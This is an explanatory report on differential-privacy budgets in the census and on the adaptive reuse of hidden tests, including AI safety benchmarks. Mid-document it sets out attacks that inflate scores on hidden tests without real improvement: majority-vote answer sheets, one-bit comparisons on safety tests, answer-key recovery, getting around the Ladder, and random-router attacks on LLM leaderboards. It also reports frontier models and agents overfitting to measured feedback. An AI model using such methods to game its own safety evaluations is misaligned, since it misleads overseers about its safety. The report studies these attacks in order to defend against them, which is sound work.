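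Blocks received little of the privacy budget because hardly anyone needs an exact figure for a single block. MGGG, a research group that studies redistricting, explains that the noise largely cancels out when analysts combine blocks into cities or districts. But some areas, including Connecticut's towns, don't fit into the census's nested geographic levels. To count their residents, the Census Bureau has to add and subtract pieces that do fit, and the noise accumulates. CTData's *An Overview of Differential Privacy in the 2020 Decennial Census* describes how the bureau addressed this by redrawing its internal block groups to follow town boundaries more closely.

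Critics objected mainly to the figures for small places. Some users wanted almost perfect accuracy for individual blocks, but the Census Bureau said this would make it impossible to protect confidentiality. In *Protecting the Confidentiality of the 2020 Census Redistricting Data* (2021), the bureau warned that subtracting one block-level table from another could give improbable results, such as many children with few adults, and advised users to combine blocks.

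Defenders accept that small areas lose precision. The Leadership Conference (2025), a civil rights coalition, argues that federal law requires the bureau to protect every household and that the bureau consulted the public before settling the details. The bureau says that modern computing has made its older method of swapping records between areas ineffective against attempts to identify people.

The final total is very high for a formal guarantee. An ε of 4.5 lets one record change the probability of a result by a factor of up to about 90, an ε of 12.2 by up to about 200,000, and an ε of 19.61 by up to about 330 million. These are worst-case limits for the release as a whole. The actual risk to a household may be much smaller, but a limit this high does little to show that.

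### Budgets that refill, rise or disappear

A small ε can be just as uninformative if the budget refills. The best-known example comes from *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017), in which Jun Tang, Aleksandra Korolova and colleagues examined the code Apple used to collect data from Mac computers. Each item sent to Apple had an ε of 1 or 2, but the system allowed a total of up to 16 a day across four uses, such as learning which emojis people type. Because the allowance was renewed every day, the permitted total for one person reached 480 after 30 days.

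Sage, the machine learning platform, also gains new budget every day, but only for new records. Apple, by contrast, renewed the same person's budget each day. If someone's habits stay the same, their daily answers are similar, and averaging them removes much of the noise.

A cap does not limit future losses if its owner can raise it at will. If an organisation reaches its cap of 5 and raises it to 8, the ε spent so far still limits what has leaked up to that point. Lowering the cap again would not undo the loss, because released answers cannot be recalled. Rogers and colleagues' privacy filter assumes a cap fixed beforehand. An organisation that keeps changing its cap needs their odometer instead, and outsiders need to see the readings.

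The timing of a budget increase also matters. The Census Bureau raised its total publicly, and gave reasons, before running the algorithm on the 2020 records for release, so the 2020 results could not have influenced the decision. If an analyst raises the cap after a disappointing answer, the data have helped determine how much more of them to reveal.

An owner can also abolish the budget. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order that took effect on 4 June, bars the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis from adding noise to any statistical product. They must instead make figures less detailed, such as by rounding or grouping them, and may withhold figures only as a last resort. The order lists accuracy as a primary objective. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) says that the order does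 not affect data already published, including the 2020 census, and that a trial product for the 2030 census is due in mid-2027.

Georgetown CCF's *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) objects that the department overrode its own statisticians without inviting public comment. Reports differ on how much data the public will lose. According to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026), officials conceded at a statistics conference in August that they would no longer be able to publish some data they had released before. The Data Foundation's *Understanding DAO 216-26* reports that the bureau's leaders said at the same conference that no data products would be discontinued. The Census Bureau acknowledges that the permitted methods can reduce how much it publishes and in what detail, especially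 for small areas and groups.

The order also ends privacy-budget accounting for new products. Tables rounded and grouped by fixed rules have no finite ε, so the bureau will have no total ε to report for them.

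## Does each score from a hidden test leak information about it?

Exact scores on a hidden test have no finite ε, just like census tables rounded by fixed rules, and they can leak a lot. Someone who cannot answer any of the questions can use the scores alone to assemble answers that do well on the hidden items but no better than chance on any others.

### The majority-vote attack

Suppose a hidden test has n = 1,000 yes/no items and a contestant fills in answer sheets at random. Each sheet follows a rule that assigns a random yes or no to every possible question, so the contestant can use it on fresh items too. The attack has four steps:

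1. Submit k random sheets and note the scores.
2. Reverse every answer on the sheets that scored below half, so that a score of 48% becomes 52%.
3. For each question, take the answer that most of the sheets now give.
4. Submit these majority answers as the final sheet.

With 100 random sheets, the final sheet scores about 60%, and with 400 it scores about 69%. On fresh items it is right 50% of the time, because the scores contained no information about those items. Submitting the best of the random sheets would have scored about 54% with 100 sheets and just under 55% with 400.

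The attack adds up many small advantages. A random sheet's score differs from half by 1.26 percentage points on average, so after the reversals the average sheet is right on 51.26% of the items. With 100 sheets, each item therefore gets an average of about 51.26 correct votes, with a standard deviation of 5. That average is a quarter of a standard deviation above an even split, so the correct answer wins about 60% of the time. With 400 sheets, the average is 5 votes above an even split and the standard deviation is 10, so the correct answer wins about 69% of the time.

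In general, the average sheet's advantage is about 0.4/√n. The surplus of correct votes grows in proportion to k, but the random variation in the count grows only with √k. While the gap between the final score and the true accuracy is fairly small, it is about

gap ≈ (1/π) × √(k/n)

Four times as many sheets double the gap, and four times as many items halve it.

The attack comes from Blum and Hardt's *The Ladder* (2015), a paper on machine learning competitions. Their version discards the sheets that score below half instead of reversing them, so it needs about twice as many submissions for the same gap. They prove that the gap grows at least in proportion to √(k/n), even if each reported score is off by as much as 1/√n. For 1,000 items, that error is about 3 percentage points, so rounding scores to the nearest percentage point would not stop the attack.

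The contestant can write all k random sheets before seeing any score, since only the final sheet depends on the scores. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) observe in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* that a single round of adaptation is enough to make exact averages misleading.

### A version for safety tests

In many safety tests, the developer knows that the model should refuse dangerous requests but not which requests are on the test. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) analyses the leak in this case, which works a little differently.

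Suppose prompts come in 200 equally common kinds, and a model misbehaves on 5% of attempts at every kind. The hidden test has 1,000 prompts and runs each one enough times to measure its failure rate exactly. The developer makes a variant that never misbehaves on one kind but misbehaves 10% of the time on another, and asks only whether it scores better than the original. The answer reveals which of the two kinds has more prompts on the test. After 100 such comparisons, covering all 200 kinds, the developer combines the changes that helped. The measured failure rate falls to about 3.75%. The true rate is still 5%, because the model has improved on half of the kinds and worsened by the same amount on the other half.

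Gallego has a computer-checked proof that one-bit comparisons of this sort inflate a score in proportion to √(k/n). The proof assumes that the developer can make candidates that behave differently on different kinds of item, which is easy when the candidates are programs.

### A limit from counting answers

The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) holds that a test set is no longer a true test set once any information from it has reached the person building the model. Counting the possible answers gives a less strict rule, because it sets an upper limit on the damage that a given amount of information can do.

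The number of bits released, b, is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different answers an evaluation could have given, summed over runs. A pass/fail verdict releases one bit. An exact score on 1,000 items can take 1,001 values, so it releases just under 10 bits.

For a model chosen without any use of the test, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that its score is wrong by more than α:

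Pr[error > α] ≤ 2e^(−2nα²)

Now suppose the developer's final model depends on the test only through b bits of answers. There are at most 2^b possible sequences of answers, and each leads to one final model. Someone who knew the developer's methods could have listed all these models before anyone drew the test items, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to each of them. The chance that any model on the list has an error above α is at most 2^b times the chance for one. Setting this equal to β and solving for α gives a limit that holds with probability at least 1 − β:

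α = √((b ln 2 + ln(2/β)) / (2n))

For n = 1,000 and β = 0.05, the limit is about 4 points with nothing released and about 19 points after 100 bits. Ten exact scores or 100 pass/fail verdicts release roughly that many bits. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) uses the same bound to study AI agents that do machine learning research.

The majority-vote attack needs only one bit per sheet, namely whether it scored at least half. This makes it easy to compare what the attack achieves with what the limit allows on a test of 1,000 items:

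| Bits released, one per sheet | Gap from the attack (points) | Limit on the error at β = 0.05 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 7 |
| 100 | 10 | 19 |
| 400 | 19 | 37 |
| 1,000 | 29 | 59 |

For long series, the values in both columns grow with the square root of the number of bits, and the limit is about twice the gap. Better mathematics could therefore lower the limit for pass/fail answers by at most a factor of two.

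Exact scores use up the allowance about ten times as fast, and the extra bits can expose the answer key. Competition contestants can usually see the questions. One who changes a single answer at a time and checks whether the score rises or falls can recover the whole key to a 1,000-item test in about 1,000 submissions. Cleverly designed answer sheets need far fewer submissions, on the order of n/log n for a test of n items, according to *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019).

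More precise scores can leak information even faster. Some competitions use log-loss, which penalises a contestant according to the probability they gave to the wrong answer. By choosing a different probability for each item, a contestant can make every combination of correct answers produce a different total, and then work out the answers from the score. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) recommends judging contestants only on items that have never contributed to a reported score.

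A larger test reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. With 12,000 items, the size of AILuminate's private English set, the limit is 1.2 points before any release and 6.4 points after ten exact scores. Very detailed feedback can make the limit useless. Gallego considers a ten-round automated search that reports speeds on three test configurations as 64-bit numbers, a total of 1,920 bits. Guaranteeing the result to within a tenth of the scale would take about 67,000 configurations, compared with about 530 if each round released a single bit.

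The bound holds whatever the developer's methods or intentions, provided that the test items are a random sample and information about them leaks only through the answers. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) applies similar counting to AI agents that keep modifying themselves. Its method divides the permitted chance of error among all possible histories of accepted and rejected changes.

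### Four measures of leakage

The number of bits released is a crude measure because it counts every possible answer equally, so a verdict that everyone could have predicted still counts as one bit. Mutual information corrects for this by measuring how much, on average, the answers reduce uncertainty about the test items. It never exceeds b, and it limits the average error.

Mutual information is an average, so it can hide a rare but severe leak. Suppose the owner of a test with 1,000 yes/no items sends the developer the full answer key one time in 100, and otherwise sends nothing. The mutual information is 10 bits, about the same as for one exact score. But when the key is sent, a developer with a worthless model can score 100%.

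*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) introduced max-information to deal with such cases. Max-information is the largest factor, in bits, by which any answer could raise the probability of any particular set of test items. If a misleading result would have a chance of 2^−100 when the model is independent of the test, its chance is at most 2^−90 with 10 bits of max-information, but could be as high as 5% with 10 bits of mutual information. An approximate version of max-information allows a small probability that the bound fails, much as δ does in differential privacy.

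The fourth measure, ε, limits how much any one test item can influence the released results. It does not track the number of bits released. Publishing the exact correct answer to item 7 releases only one bit, but no finite ε covers it. A noisy score printed to fifteen decimal places counts as many bits and may still have a small ε.

| Measure | What it limits | Can an auditor compute it from a log? |
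|---|---|---|
| Bits released | The chance of a large error | Yes, if the log records what answers each run could have given |
| Mutual information | The average error | No, but b is an upper limit |
| Max-information | The chance of a large error | No, but b or ε gives an upper limit |
| ε | The influence of one item, and through it the chance of a large error | Yes, if every answer had noise and the log records the settings |

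Neither information measure can be calculated from a log alone, because both depend on how probable other sets of test items and other answers were. Max-information is useful for combining different kinds of answer, because its values can be added even when the developer adapts to earlier answers. Releasing b bits gives an approximate max-information of at most b + log₂(1/β), or about 104 bits for b = 100 and β = 0.05.

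The conversion from ε to bits depends on how the test items were chosen. For 1,000 randomly drawn items, a total ε of 0.1 corresponds to at most about 13 bits. But the proof that noisy and exact scores can be added together requires a conversion that holds however the owner chose the items, which gives 144 bits. A total that combines both kinds of score can therefore greatly overstate the leakage.

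### Why private answers are also valid

If answers are differentially private with respect to the test items, a model built from those answers cannot overfit the items much. This is partly because processing released answers causes no further privacy loss. A developer's next model results from such processing, however complicated the developer's reasoning, so the choice of model is also differentially private.

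The second step is to exchange one test item for a fresh item of the same kind. Both came from the same population, so the owner was just as likely to have drawn the resulting test. Differential privacy limits the effect of this exchange: the probability that the developer's final model gets the original item right changes by a factor of at most e^ε. But the original item is no longer on the test, so it is now a new case for the model. On average, then, the test score is at most e^ε times the accuracy on fresh items. If the true accuracy averages 50% and ε is 0.1, the test score can average at most 55.3%.

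This covers only the average gap between the score and the true accuracy. In 2014, Dwork and colleagues proved that a large gap is also improbable. Their 2015 version of the result says that, for n test items and a total privacy budget of ε, the chance that the score exceeds the true accuracy by ε or more is at most 3e^(−ε²n). With 1,000 items and a total ε of 0.1, the chance of a gap of 10 points or more is at most about one in 7,000.

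The noisy answers must also be accurate enough to use. If each answer is close to the test score, and privacy keeps that score close to the true accuracy, then the answer is also close to the true accuracy. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) concludes that a designer only needs to make private answers accurate on the test sample.

This requirement is demanding on a small test. Changing one item moves a score by at most 1/n. Suppose ten scores share a total ε of 0.1 under basic composition. The Laplace noise on each score then has a standard deviation of 14 percentage points for a test of 1,000 items and 1.2 points for one of 12,000.

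The more economical composition rules allow a small failure probability δ, which makes the guarantee harder to use. One version that Dwork and colleagues quote in 2015 limits the gap only to 13ε. Holding the gap to 10 points with δ = 0.00001 would require about 460,000 items. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Bassily, Nissim and colleagues, 2015) gives a simpler proof with the best possible rates. It also shows that weaker kinds of stability give correspondingly weaker guarantees.

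### How many adaptive queries can anyone answer?

If a data holder returns exact averages, the number of adaptive queries it can safely answer grows only in proportion to n, the number of test items. Adding independent noise to the answers raises this to roughly n². Dwork and colleagues also found a method that can answer a number of queries nearly exponential in n, but its running time is exponential in the number of attributes that describe each item.

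Two results suggest that no efficient method can accurately answer many more than n² adaptive queries. *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, the limit is at most about n³. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowered this bound to about n², which nearly matches what adding noise achieves.

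Their proofs adapt codes designed to trace pirated copies. An adversary who knows the true population designs queries so that accurate answers gradually reveal which items are in the sample. The adversary then submits a query whose answer in the sample differs from its answer in the population. The attack requires items with many attributes.

For a test of 1,000 items, n² is a million queries, far more than a developer would run by hand. The hardness results therefore matter less for most safety tests than the √(k/n) growth, which already produces a large gap after 100 runs. The hardness results also apply to a data holder who has to answer every query accurately, so mechanisms that answer only some questions can avoid them.

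### What an ordinary developer extracts

All these limits describe what a determined adversary could learn. Ordinary developers do not submit random answers, and many changes that raise a score would also help on fresh items. Reused benchmarks have often shown less overfitting than the worst case allows. Blum and Hardt suggest that one reason is that analysts who respond only to clear improvements on the previous best score learn little from the test.

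Feldman and colleagues show that the number of queries needed for a given gap grows at least in proportion to the number of possible answers per item. Their best attack on ImageNet, an image benchmark with 50,000 test items and 1,000 possible labels, gained about 3 points after 5,000 queries. By the formula above, the majority-vote attack on a yes/no test of the same size would gain about 10 points after as many queries. Feldman and colleagues doubt that a well-intentioned practitioner would carry out such an attack by accident.

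Richer feedback makes the attack easier. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) attacked four language-model benchmarks using random routers, which send each prompt to one of two models. They submitted thousands of routers and combined them by majority vote. In one condition, they saw a router's overall score only if it set a new record. In the other, they saw a router's score on each task unless an earlier router had matched or beaten it on every task.

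Allouah and Duchi compared scores on the reused items with scores on held-out ones, and took the 90th percentile of the gap over repeated trials. Averaged over the benchmarks, this percentile was 4.1 points with overall records and 8.4 with task scores. The attacker came first on the reused items but not on the held-out items in 49% of trials with overall records and 95% with task scores. A safety test that reports a separate score for each hazard gives detailed feedback similar to task scores. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in ordinary development.

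Bertran and colleagues tested how much information a successful developer needs. They had AI agents improve models on eight machine learning tasks, then summarised each winning strategy in a prompt of at most 32 tokens (word fragments). New agents given only this prompt and the training data largely reproduced the results. Agents that learned only whether each attempt beat the previous best did at least as well as agents that saw full scores.

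This suggests, but does not guarantee, that good strategies depend on few details of the test. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, a 32-token prompt could contain more than 500 bits. On 5,000 items, the bound would then allow an error of about 20 points. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose, because useful prompts draw on a much smaller set of familiar choices.

The same agents overfitted when the researchers gave them the validation data and told them to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result. Short prompts could not reproduce these gains.

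Overfitting can also happen without any such instruction. In Gallego's experiments, three frontier models rewrote programs for graphics processors over 10 to 15 rounds and received detailed speed measurements after each one. Of 53 programs that became faster on the measured configurations, 16 failed to improve on a held-out one. One program became eight times as fast on the measured configurations but 10% slower elsewhere. Two of the 16 failures had explanations other than overfitting, such as hardware already running at its limit. Because they used so few configurations and such detailed feedback, these searches were much more prone to overfitting than a developer who receives a single score on thousands of hidden prompts.

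An auditor cannot tell a careful developer from an exploitative one by reading a log of answers. If one developer ignores 100 pass/fail verdicts and another feeds them into a majority vote, the log shows 100 bits released in both cases. Measuring how much either developer overfitted requires testing their models on fresh items.

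## Can a hidden test be reused safely if its answers are limited?

Fresh test items are expensive, so test owners want to reuse the ones they have as much as they can. They can make each answer less exact or answer only some questions. Both approaches have mathematical guarantees, but these often require far more items than a safety test contains.

### Noise on every score

Swapping one item for another in a test of n items changes the average score by at most 1/n. To release a score at a given ε, the owner therefore adds Laplace noise with a scale of 1/(nε). The table compares this noise at ε = 0.1 with the sampling error for a model that fails on 5% of items.

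| Test items | Standard deviation of the noise (points) | Sampling error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| 12,000 | 0.12 | 0.2 |

The noise shrinks as 1/n and the sampling error as 1/√n, so they are equal at about 4,200 items. On a larger test, the noise in a single score hardly matters. On a test of 100 long scenarios, a model that fails five of them could easily get a reported failure rate of 19%, or of −9%.

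Raising ε to 1 would reduce the noise on 100 items to 1.4 points, but it would also remove most of the protection. A model with a true accuracy of 37% could then average nearly 100% on the test. The upper bound on the probability that the test score and true accuracy differ by more than ε is 6e^(−ε²n). Even at ε = 0.1, this bound exceeds 1 when n is 100, so it guarantees nothing.

These figures are for a single score. If 100 scores share a total ε of 0.1 under basic composition, the noise in each has a standard deviation of 12 points even on 12,000 items. Dwork and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between two errors. Exact scores match the test but may not hold for new cases, while a constant answer cannot overfit the test but is useless.

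Noise may also help at levels too low for a formal guarantee. In *Climbing a shaky ladder*, Hardt (2017) simulated the majority-vote attack against noisy scores. Noise three times as large as the chance variation in a random answer sheet's score mostly neutralised the attack. On 1,000 yes/no items, that is 4.7 points, which by the arithmetic of the attack would cut the gap after 400 sheets from 19 points to about 6. An attacker who sent ten times as many sheets would restore the 19-point gap, so the owner still needs to limit the number of submissions.

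### Answering only when two data sets disagree

Noise on every answer is wasteful if most answers tell the developer nothing new. Dwork and colleagues proposed a method in 2015, called Thresholdout, that saves the budget for the surprises. It assumes that the developer has a training set of the same kind as the hidden set and can use it freely. The owner of the hidden set then proceeds as follows:

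1. Choose a threshold T, such as 4 percentage points, and a budget of B disagreements. Add Laplace noise to the threshold and keep the result secret.
2. For each model the developer submits, compute the score on both sets. Compare the difference with the secret threshold plus fresh noise.
3. If the difference is smaller, return the training-set score. This uses none of the budget.
4. If the difference is larger, return the hidden-set score with noise added. Deduct one from B and draw new noise for the threshold.
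5. Stop answering when B reaches zero.

Suppose a model fails on 3% of the training items and 5% of the hidden items. The difference is well below 4 points, so the developer will probably receive the 3% figure. If another model fails on 1% of the training items and 9% of the hidden ones, the developer will probably receive a figure near 9%, and the number of disagreements the owner can still allow falls by one.

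Step 3 uses no budget because one draw of threshold noise protects a whole run of agreements. Swapping a hidden item moves every difference by at most 1/n, so a secret threshold 1/n higher would still have produced the same run of agreements. The total ε therefore does not depend on the number of agreements. It is 2B/(σn), where σ is the scale of the noise on released scores. With 10,000 hidden items, a σ of 1 point and ten disagreements, the total ε is 0.2.

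More submissions still slightly reduce accuracy, because a longer series is more likely to include an extreme draw of noise. The number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions, as it would if the developer had fixed all the models in advance.

The constants in the proof are very large, however. Suppose the owner wants 1,000 answers to be within 10 points of the truth, with 95% probability and a budget of ten disagreements. The proof requires about 17 million hidden items. By Hoeffding's inequality, writing a fresh test for each of the 1,000 models would take about 530,000 items in total. Reusing the hidden test with this guarantee takes fewer items than writing fresh tests only after tens of thousands of submissions.

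### The Thresholdout simulation

Dwork and colleagues did not intend the settings in their proof for direct use, and their simulation used much less noise than those settings require. They generated 10,000 training records and 10,000 hidden records, each with 10,000 attributes and a label of +1 or −1. The labels were random, so no classifier could be right more than 50% of the time on new data.

The simulated analyst looked for attributes correlated with the label in the same direction on both sets. The analyst then took the 500 with the strongest correlations in the training set, predicted each label from their combined vote and scored the result on the hidden set. With exact answers, the reported accuracy was over 63% on both sets. The analyst had used the hidden set only for choosing attributes and for the final score, but this still made the score wrong by 13 points.

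With Thresholdout set to a threshold of 4 points, the classifier no longer overfitted the hidden set. The reported accuracy could still be wrong by up to 4 points, because the method returns the training-set accuracy whenever it is within 4 points of the hidden-set accuracy.

In another version of the simulation, 20 of the attributes were weakly related to the label, enough to predict it with at most about 61% accuracy. The analyst still found a good classifier through Thresholdout, so limiting the answers did not hide a real pattern. The simulation averaged 100 runs of a single analysis procedure on artificial data. It shows that the method can work with modest noise, but not how much noise other developers would need.

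### Using Thresholdout for a safety test

A public practice set could replace the training set. For example, AILuminate's public and private prompts come from the same pool. Dwork and colleagues also describe a one-sided version that reacts only when the training score looks better than the hidden one. This would suit a safety test, where the main worry is a model that looks safer than it is.

Developers will naturally train on the public prompts, which weakens this method. A model that has learned those prompts will do much better on them than on the hidden ones, and each such model uses up one disagreement from the budget. Nakkiran and Błasiok, in *The Generic Holdout*, point out that the budget runs out quickly when many of the analyst's proposals overfit. The owner would then have to stop testing, perhaps just before a release.

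### Answering only pass or fail

Nakkiran and Błasiok propose returning only whether a proposal passes on the hidden data, and stopping after the first pass or the first few. They designed this for scientists who want to confirm a few hypotheses, but a safety test with a fixed pass mark has the same form.

The number of bits released depends heavily on the stopping rule. If a developer makes up to 1,000 attempts and stops at the first pass, the pass can come on any attempt or never, which gives 1,001 possible outcomes, or about 10 bits. On a test of 1,000 items, the limit from counting answers is then 7 points, compared with 59 points for 1,000 verdicts in any order. Allowing up to ten passes would release about 78 bits and raise the limit to 17 points.

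Nakkiran and Błasiok give an intuitive reason why failures reveal so little. Without consulting the hidden data, a scientist could assume that every idea will fail and list the ideas they would try next. If the ideas really do fail, the scientist will try the same ones in the same order. Writing the whole list in advance would be far too much work, but because it could be done, the failures add no information about the hidden data.

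They suggest that scientific journals could hold the hidden data and return a single bit for each submitted hypothesis. A researcher can keep another small hidden set to measure the strength of a confirmed result. A developer could do the same to report a failure rate for the model that passes. However, a developer whose model fails learns nothing about how far it was from passing.

### Publishing only clear improvements

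Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competitions, in which the organiser needs an accurate score only for the current leader. The organiser chooses a step size. If a submission beats the previous best score by more than one step, the organiser publishes its score, rounded to the nearest step. Otherwise, the contestant sees the previous best score again.

Suppose the step is 1 point and the best failure rate so far is 6%. A model that fails on 5.6% of items gets the answer 6%. One that fails on 4.8% gets 5%, which becomes the new best rate. If the next model fails on 7.5%, the answer is still 5%.

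Publishing a new score only when it beats the previous best by a set step permits many more submissions, because the published score can improve only a limited number of times. With a step of 5 points, it can improve about 20 times between 100% and zero. Everything the contestant saw can be reconstructed from when each improvement came and what the new score was. By Blum and Hardt's count, this record takes about 430 bits for 10,000 submissions and 580 for a million. Exact scores on a 12,000-item test would release about 135,000 bits over 10,000 submissions.

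On a test of that size, the Ladder's published score would, with 95% probability, be within about 16 points of the truth after 10,000 submissions and 18 after a million. This guarantee is weak, but it barely worsens with more submissions. For k submissions and n test items, the error with the best choice of step is at most on the order of (log k/n)^(1/3), while publishing exact scores allows an error that grows with √(k/n).

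Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets the step automatically, by requiring an improvement larger than its own standard error. They tested this version in two ways:

- They ran the majority-vote attack on 4,000 hidden yes/no labels. Exact scores soon became badly biased. The Ladder's error stayed within what chance would produce in the best of the same number of random sheets, because each new record makes the next one harder to reach.
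- They replayed 1,785 real submissions by 200 teams to a competition on the website Kaggle. The Ladder's rankings were very close to the original ones, and the differences were not statistically significant. The teams had overfitted little in the first place, so this shows only that the Ladder did not spoil a sound leaderboard.

Hardt suggests that a company could use the same method for its internal benchmarks. The Ladder has a serious drawback for safety tests, though, because it gives the same answer whether a model is slightly better than the record or much worse. To catch a new checkpoint that has become more dangerous, the test's owner would have to add a separate warning, and each warning would reveal something about the hidden items.

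### Getting around the Ladder

Random answer sheets soon stop breaking the record, so an attacker stops receiving feedback. Hardt found that attackers who already know the answers to some easy items can get around this by answering those items wrong at first, then correcting a few on each new sheet. Each sheet then beats the record by enough for the Ladder to publish its score, which also reflects the random guesses on the other items.

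Because of this attack, no method that publishes nearly exact scores can guarantee an error much smaller than n^(−1/3). Hardt's remedy, the Shaky Ladder, adds noise to both the comparison with the record and the published score, and its error shrinks as n^(−0.4), ignoring logarithms. Halving the guaranteed error takes about eight times as many items with the Ladder, about 5.7 times as many with the Shaky Ladder, and four times as many if the contestant fixes every submission in advance. Nobody has yet shown whether adaptive submissions could also reach that last rate.

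The Ladder also loses much of its advantage if one contestant can open several accounts, each with its own record. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that M accounts require about M times as many test items for the same error. A developer whose ten teams share results would pose the same problem as a contestant with ten accounts, unless the test's owner kept a single record for the whole company.

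### Tests with many scores

The Ladder works because there is only one best score to beat. A safety test may report separate scores for cyberattacks, weapons and self-harm, and users may disagree about how much each should count. A model that is mediocre overall can then be the best so far under some users' weightings.

Allouah and Duchi study a leaderboard with d criteria. In each round, a developer submits a model and a user chooses how to weight the criteria. The owner reports the best score so far under those weights. With the target accuracy held constant, they prove that the number of items needed depends on d as follows:

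- For a fixed number of criteria, it grows with log k, as it does with a single score.
- Once the number of criteria reaches some constant multiple of log k, it grows with √k, as it would if the owner had to answer k arbitrary adaptive queries.

Between these two cases, the number of items needed grows exponentially with the number of criteria. The difference matters for a long series, because going from 1,000 submissions to a million doubles log k but makes √k about 32 times as large. The theorem does not specify the constant, so it does not show whether a test with twelve hazards, such as AILuminate, is already in the harder case. It is also a worst-case result, about the number of items needed to withstand any possible developer.

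The √k growth remains even if the owner hides the scores and announces only which model is best. In the proof, the developer submits pairs of models, one with an unknown score and one with a score that the developer has set. The developer learns from each announcement which score is better, and narrows down the unknown score by repeating the comparison with different known scores.

### Frontier capacity

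Allouah and Duchi trace the difficulty to a quantity they call frontier capacity. It is the largest number of models that can be submitted in sequence so that each beats all earlier ones by a fixed margin under some permitted weighting.

Their example has three models and two criteria, which can be read as failure rates on two hazards:

| Model | Hazard 1 | Hazard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 90% |
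| B | 40% | 40% |
| C | 90% | 10% |

With equal weights, B averages 40% and beats A, which averages 50%. If only hazard 2 counts, C beats A and B by at least 30 points. Each newcomer therefore sets a record under some weighting, by at least 10 points, although C is no better than A on average.

With a single score and a 10-point margin, the capacity is 11. If users may ask about twelve hazards separately, it is 121. If they may combine the hazards in any proportions, the capacity can grow exponentially with the number of hazards. Each record gives the developer another figure that reflects which items happen to be in the hidden test, so a larger capacity means more opportunities to overfit.

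An owner can protect a test by limiting the comparisons people can make with it, for example by publishing only the best score so far on each hazard. Users who care about a particular mixture of hazards then could not reliably compare models. Publishing every model's full set of scores removes this protection, because anyone can then calculate any weighted average.

### The Frontier Ladder

Allouah and Duchi also propose a version of the Ladder for many criteria. The owner keeps a list of score profiles, each containing a model's scores on all the criteria. When a new model arrives, the owner checks whether it beats everything on the list by a margin under any permitted weighting. The check uses noise as Thresholdout does. If the model passes, the owner adds noise to its profile and puts it on the list. The owner answers all requests using only the list.

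The check has to cover every permitted weighting, not just the one the current user chose. If A is on the list and C arrives while a user is asking about hazard 1, C looks useless for that question, but an owner who discarded it would give a wrong answer to the next user who asked about hazard 2.

Frontier capacity limits how many profiles can join the list, and the number of items needed grows roughly with the square root of that limit. When the capacity is very large, ignoring the list and adding noise to each answer directly works better, which gives the √k growth. So far, the Frontier Ladder has only a theoretical guarantee. Allouah and Duchi ask whether a simpler and faster method could work with realistic numbers of items.

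### Attacks on four benchmarks

In Allouah and Duchi's experiments with random routers, the attacker made 2,048 submissions to one benchmark and 32,768 to each of the others. The table gives the share of trials that ended with a false winner, meaning a final router that came first only on the reused items. The share averaged 95.2% with multi-criteria feedback and 48.5% with a single score.

| Benchmark | Criteria | Reused items | Submissions | False winners, many criteria | False winners, one score |
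|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 32,768 | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 2,048 | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 32,768 | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 1,278 | 32,768 | 100% | 61.2% |

Each percentage comes from 250 random divisions of the items. The final router did not rank first on the held-out items in any trial.

The contrast was greatest on HELM Lite, which has the most criteria. About 13,000 of the random routers in each trial received multi-criteria feedback, because no earlier submission was at least as good on every task. With a single score, only two random routers set a record across all 250 trials, so the attacker gained almost no information. On LiveBench, which had only 204 reused items, a single score was enough to produce a false winner in three-quarters of the trials.

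Requiring a larger improvement before giving feedback reduced false winners, but less so with many criteria. When a router on HELM Capabilities had to improve by more than half a percentage point, false winners fell to 66.8% with many criteria and 8.4% with one score. Larger margins reduced them further, but very large margins also kept real improvements off the leaderboard, which made the published best scores less accurate.

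The attacker in these experiments deliberately exploited the feedback. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary model development runs into the same problem. To find out, researchers would have to trace which comparisons guided the design of later models, then check whether those models' gains persist on fresh test items.

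## How much overfitting from repeated testing has been found?

In 2019, groups led by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, compared models' scores on reused and fresh items for two image benchmarks and for Kaggle competitions. They found far less overfitting than the worst case allows. But most of those tests were large, and people did most of the development work. Experiments from 2026 in which AI models did the searching had more mixed results.

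### Fresh copies of two image tests

CIFAR-10, like ImageNet, is a collection of labelled photographs. For almost ten years, researchers had compared image classifiers on the same test images, and they often tuned settings directly on them. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. They took the images from the original sources, followed the original labelling instructions, and scored a decade's worth of models on the old and new images.

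Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. But the order of the models hardly changed, and on ImageNet the new scores closely followed a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

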